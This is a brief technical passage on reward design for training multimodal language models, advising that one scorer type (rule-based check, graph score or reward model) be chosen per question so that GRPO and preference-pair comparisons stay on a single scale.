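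A third option, from *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025), is to use only one scorer at a time. That method, for models that handle images as well as text, uses a rule-based check for verifiable answers and a reward model for open-ended ones. With a graph, a builder should choose the scorer for each question rather than for each answer, because a graph score of 0.89 for one answer can't be meaningfully compared with a reward-model score of 2.0 for another. If all the answers to a question are scored the same way, the difference in scale does little harm, because GRPO and preference pairs only compare answers to the same question.
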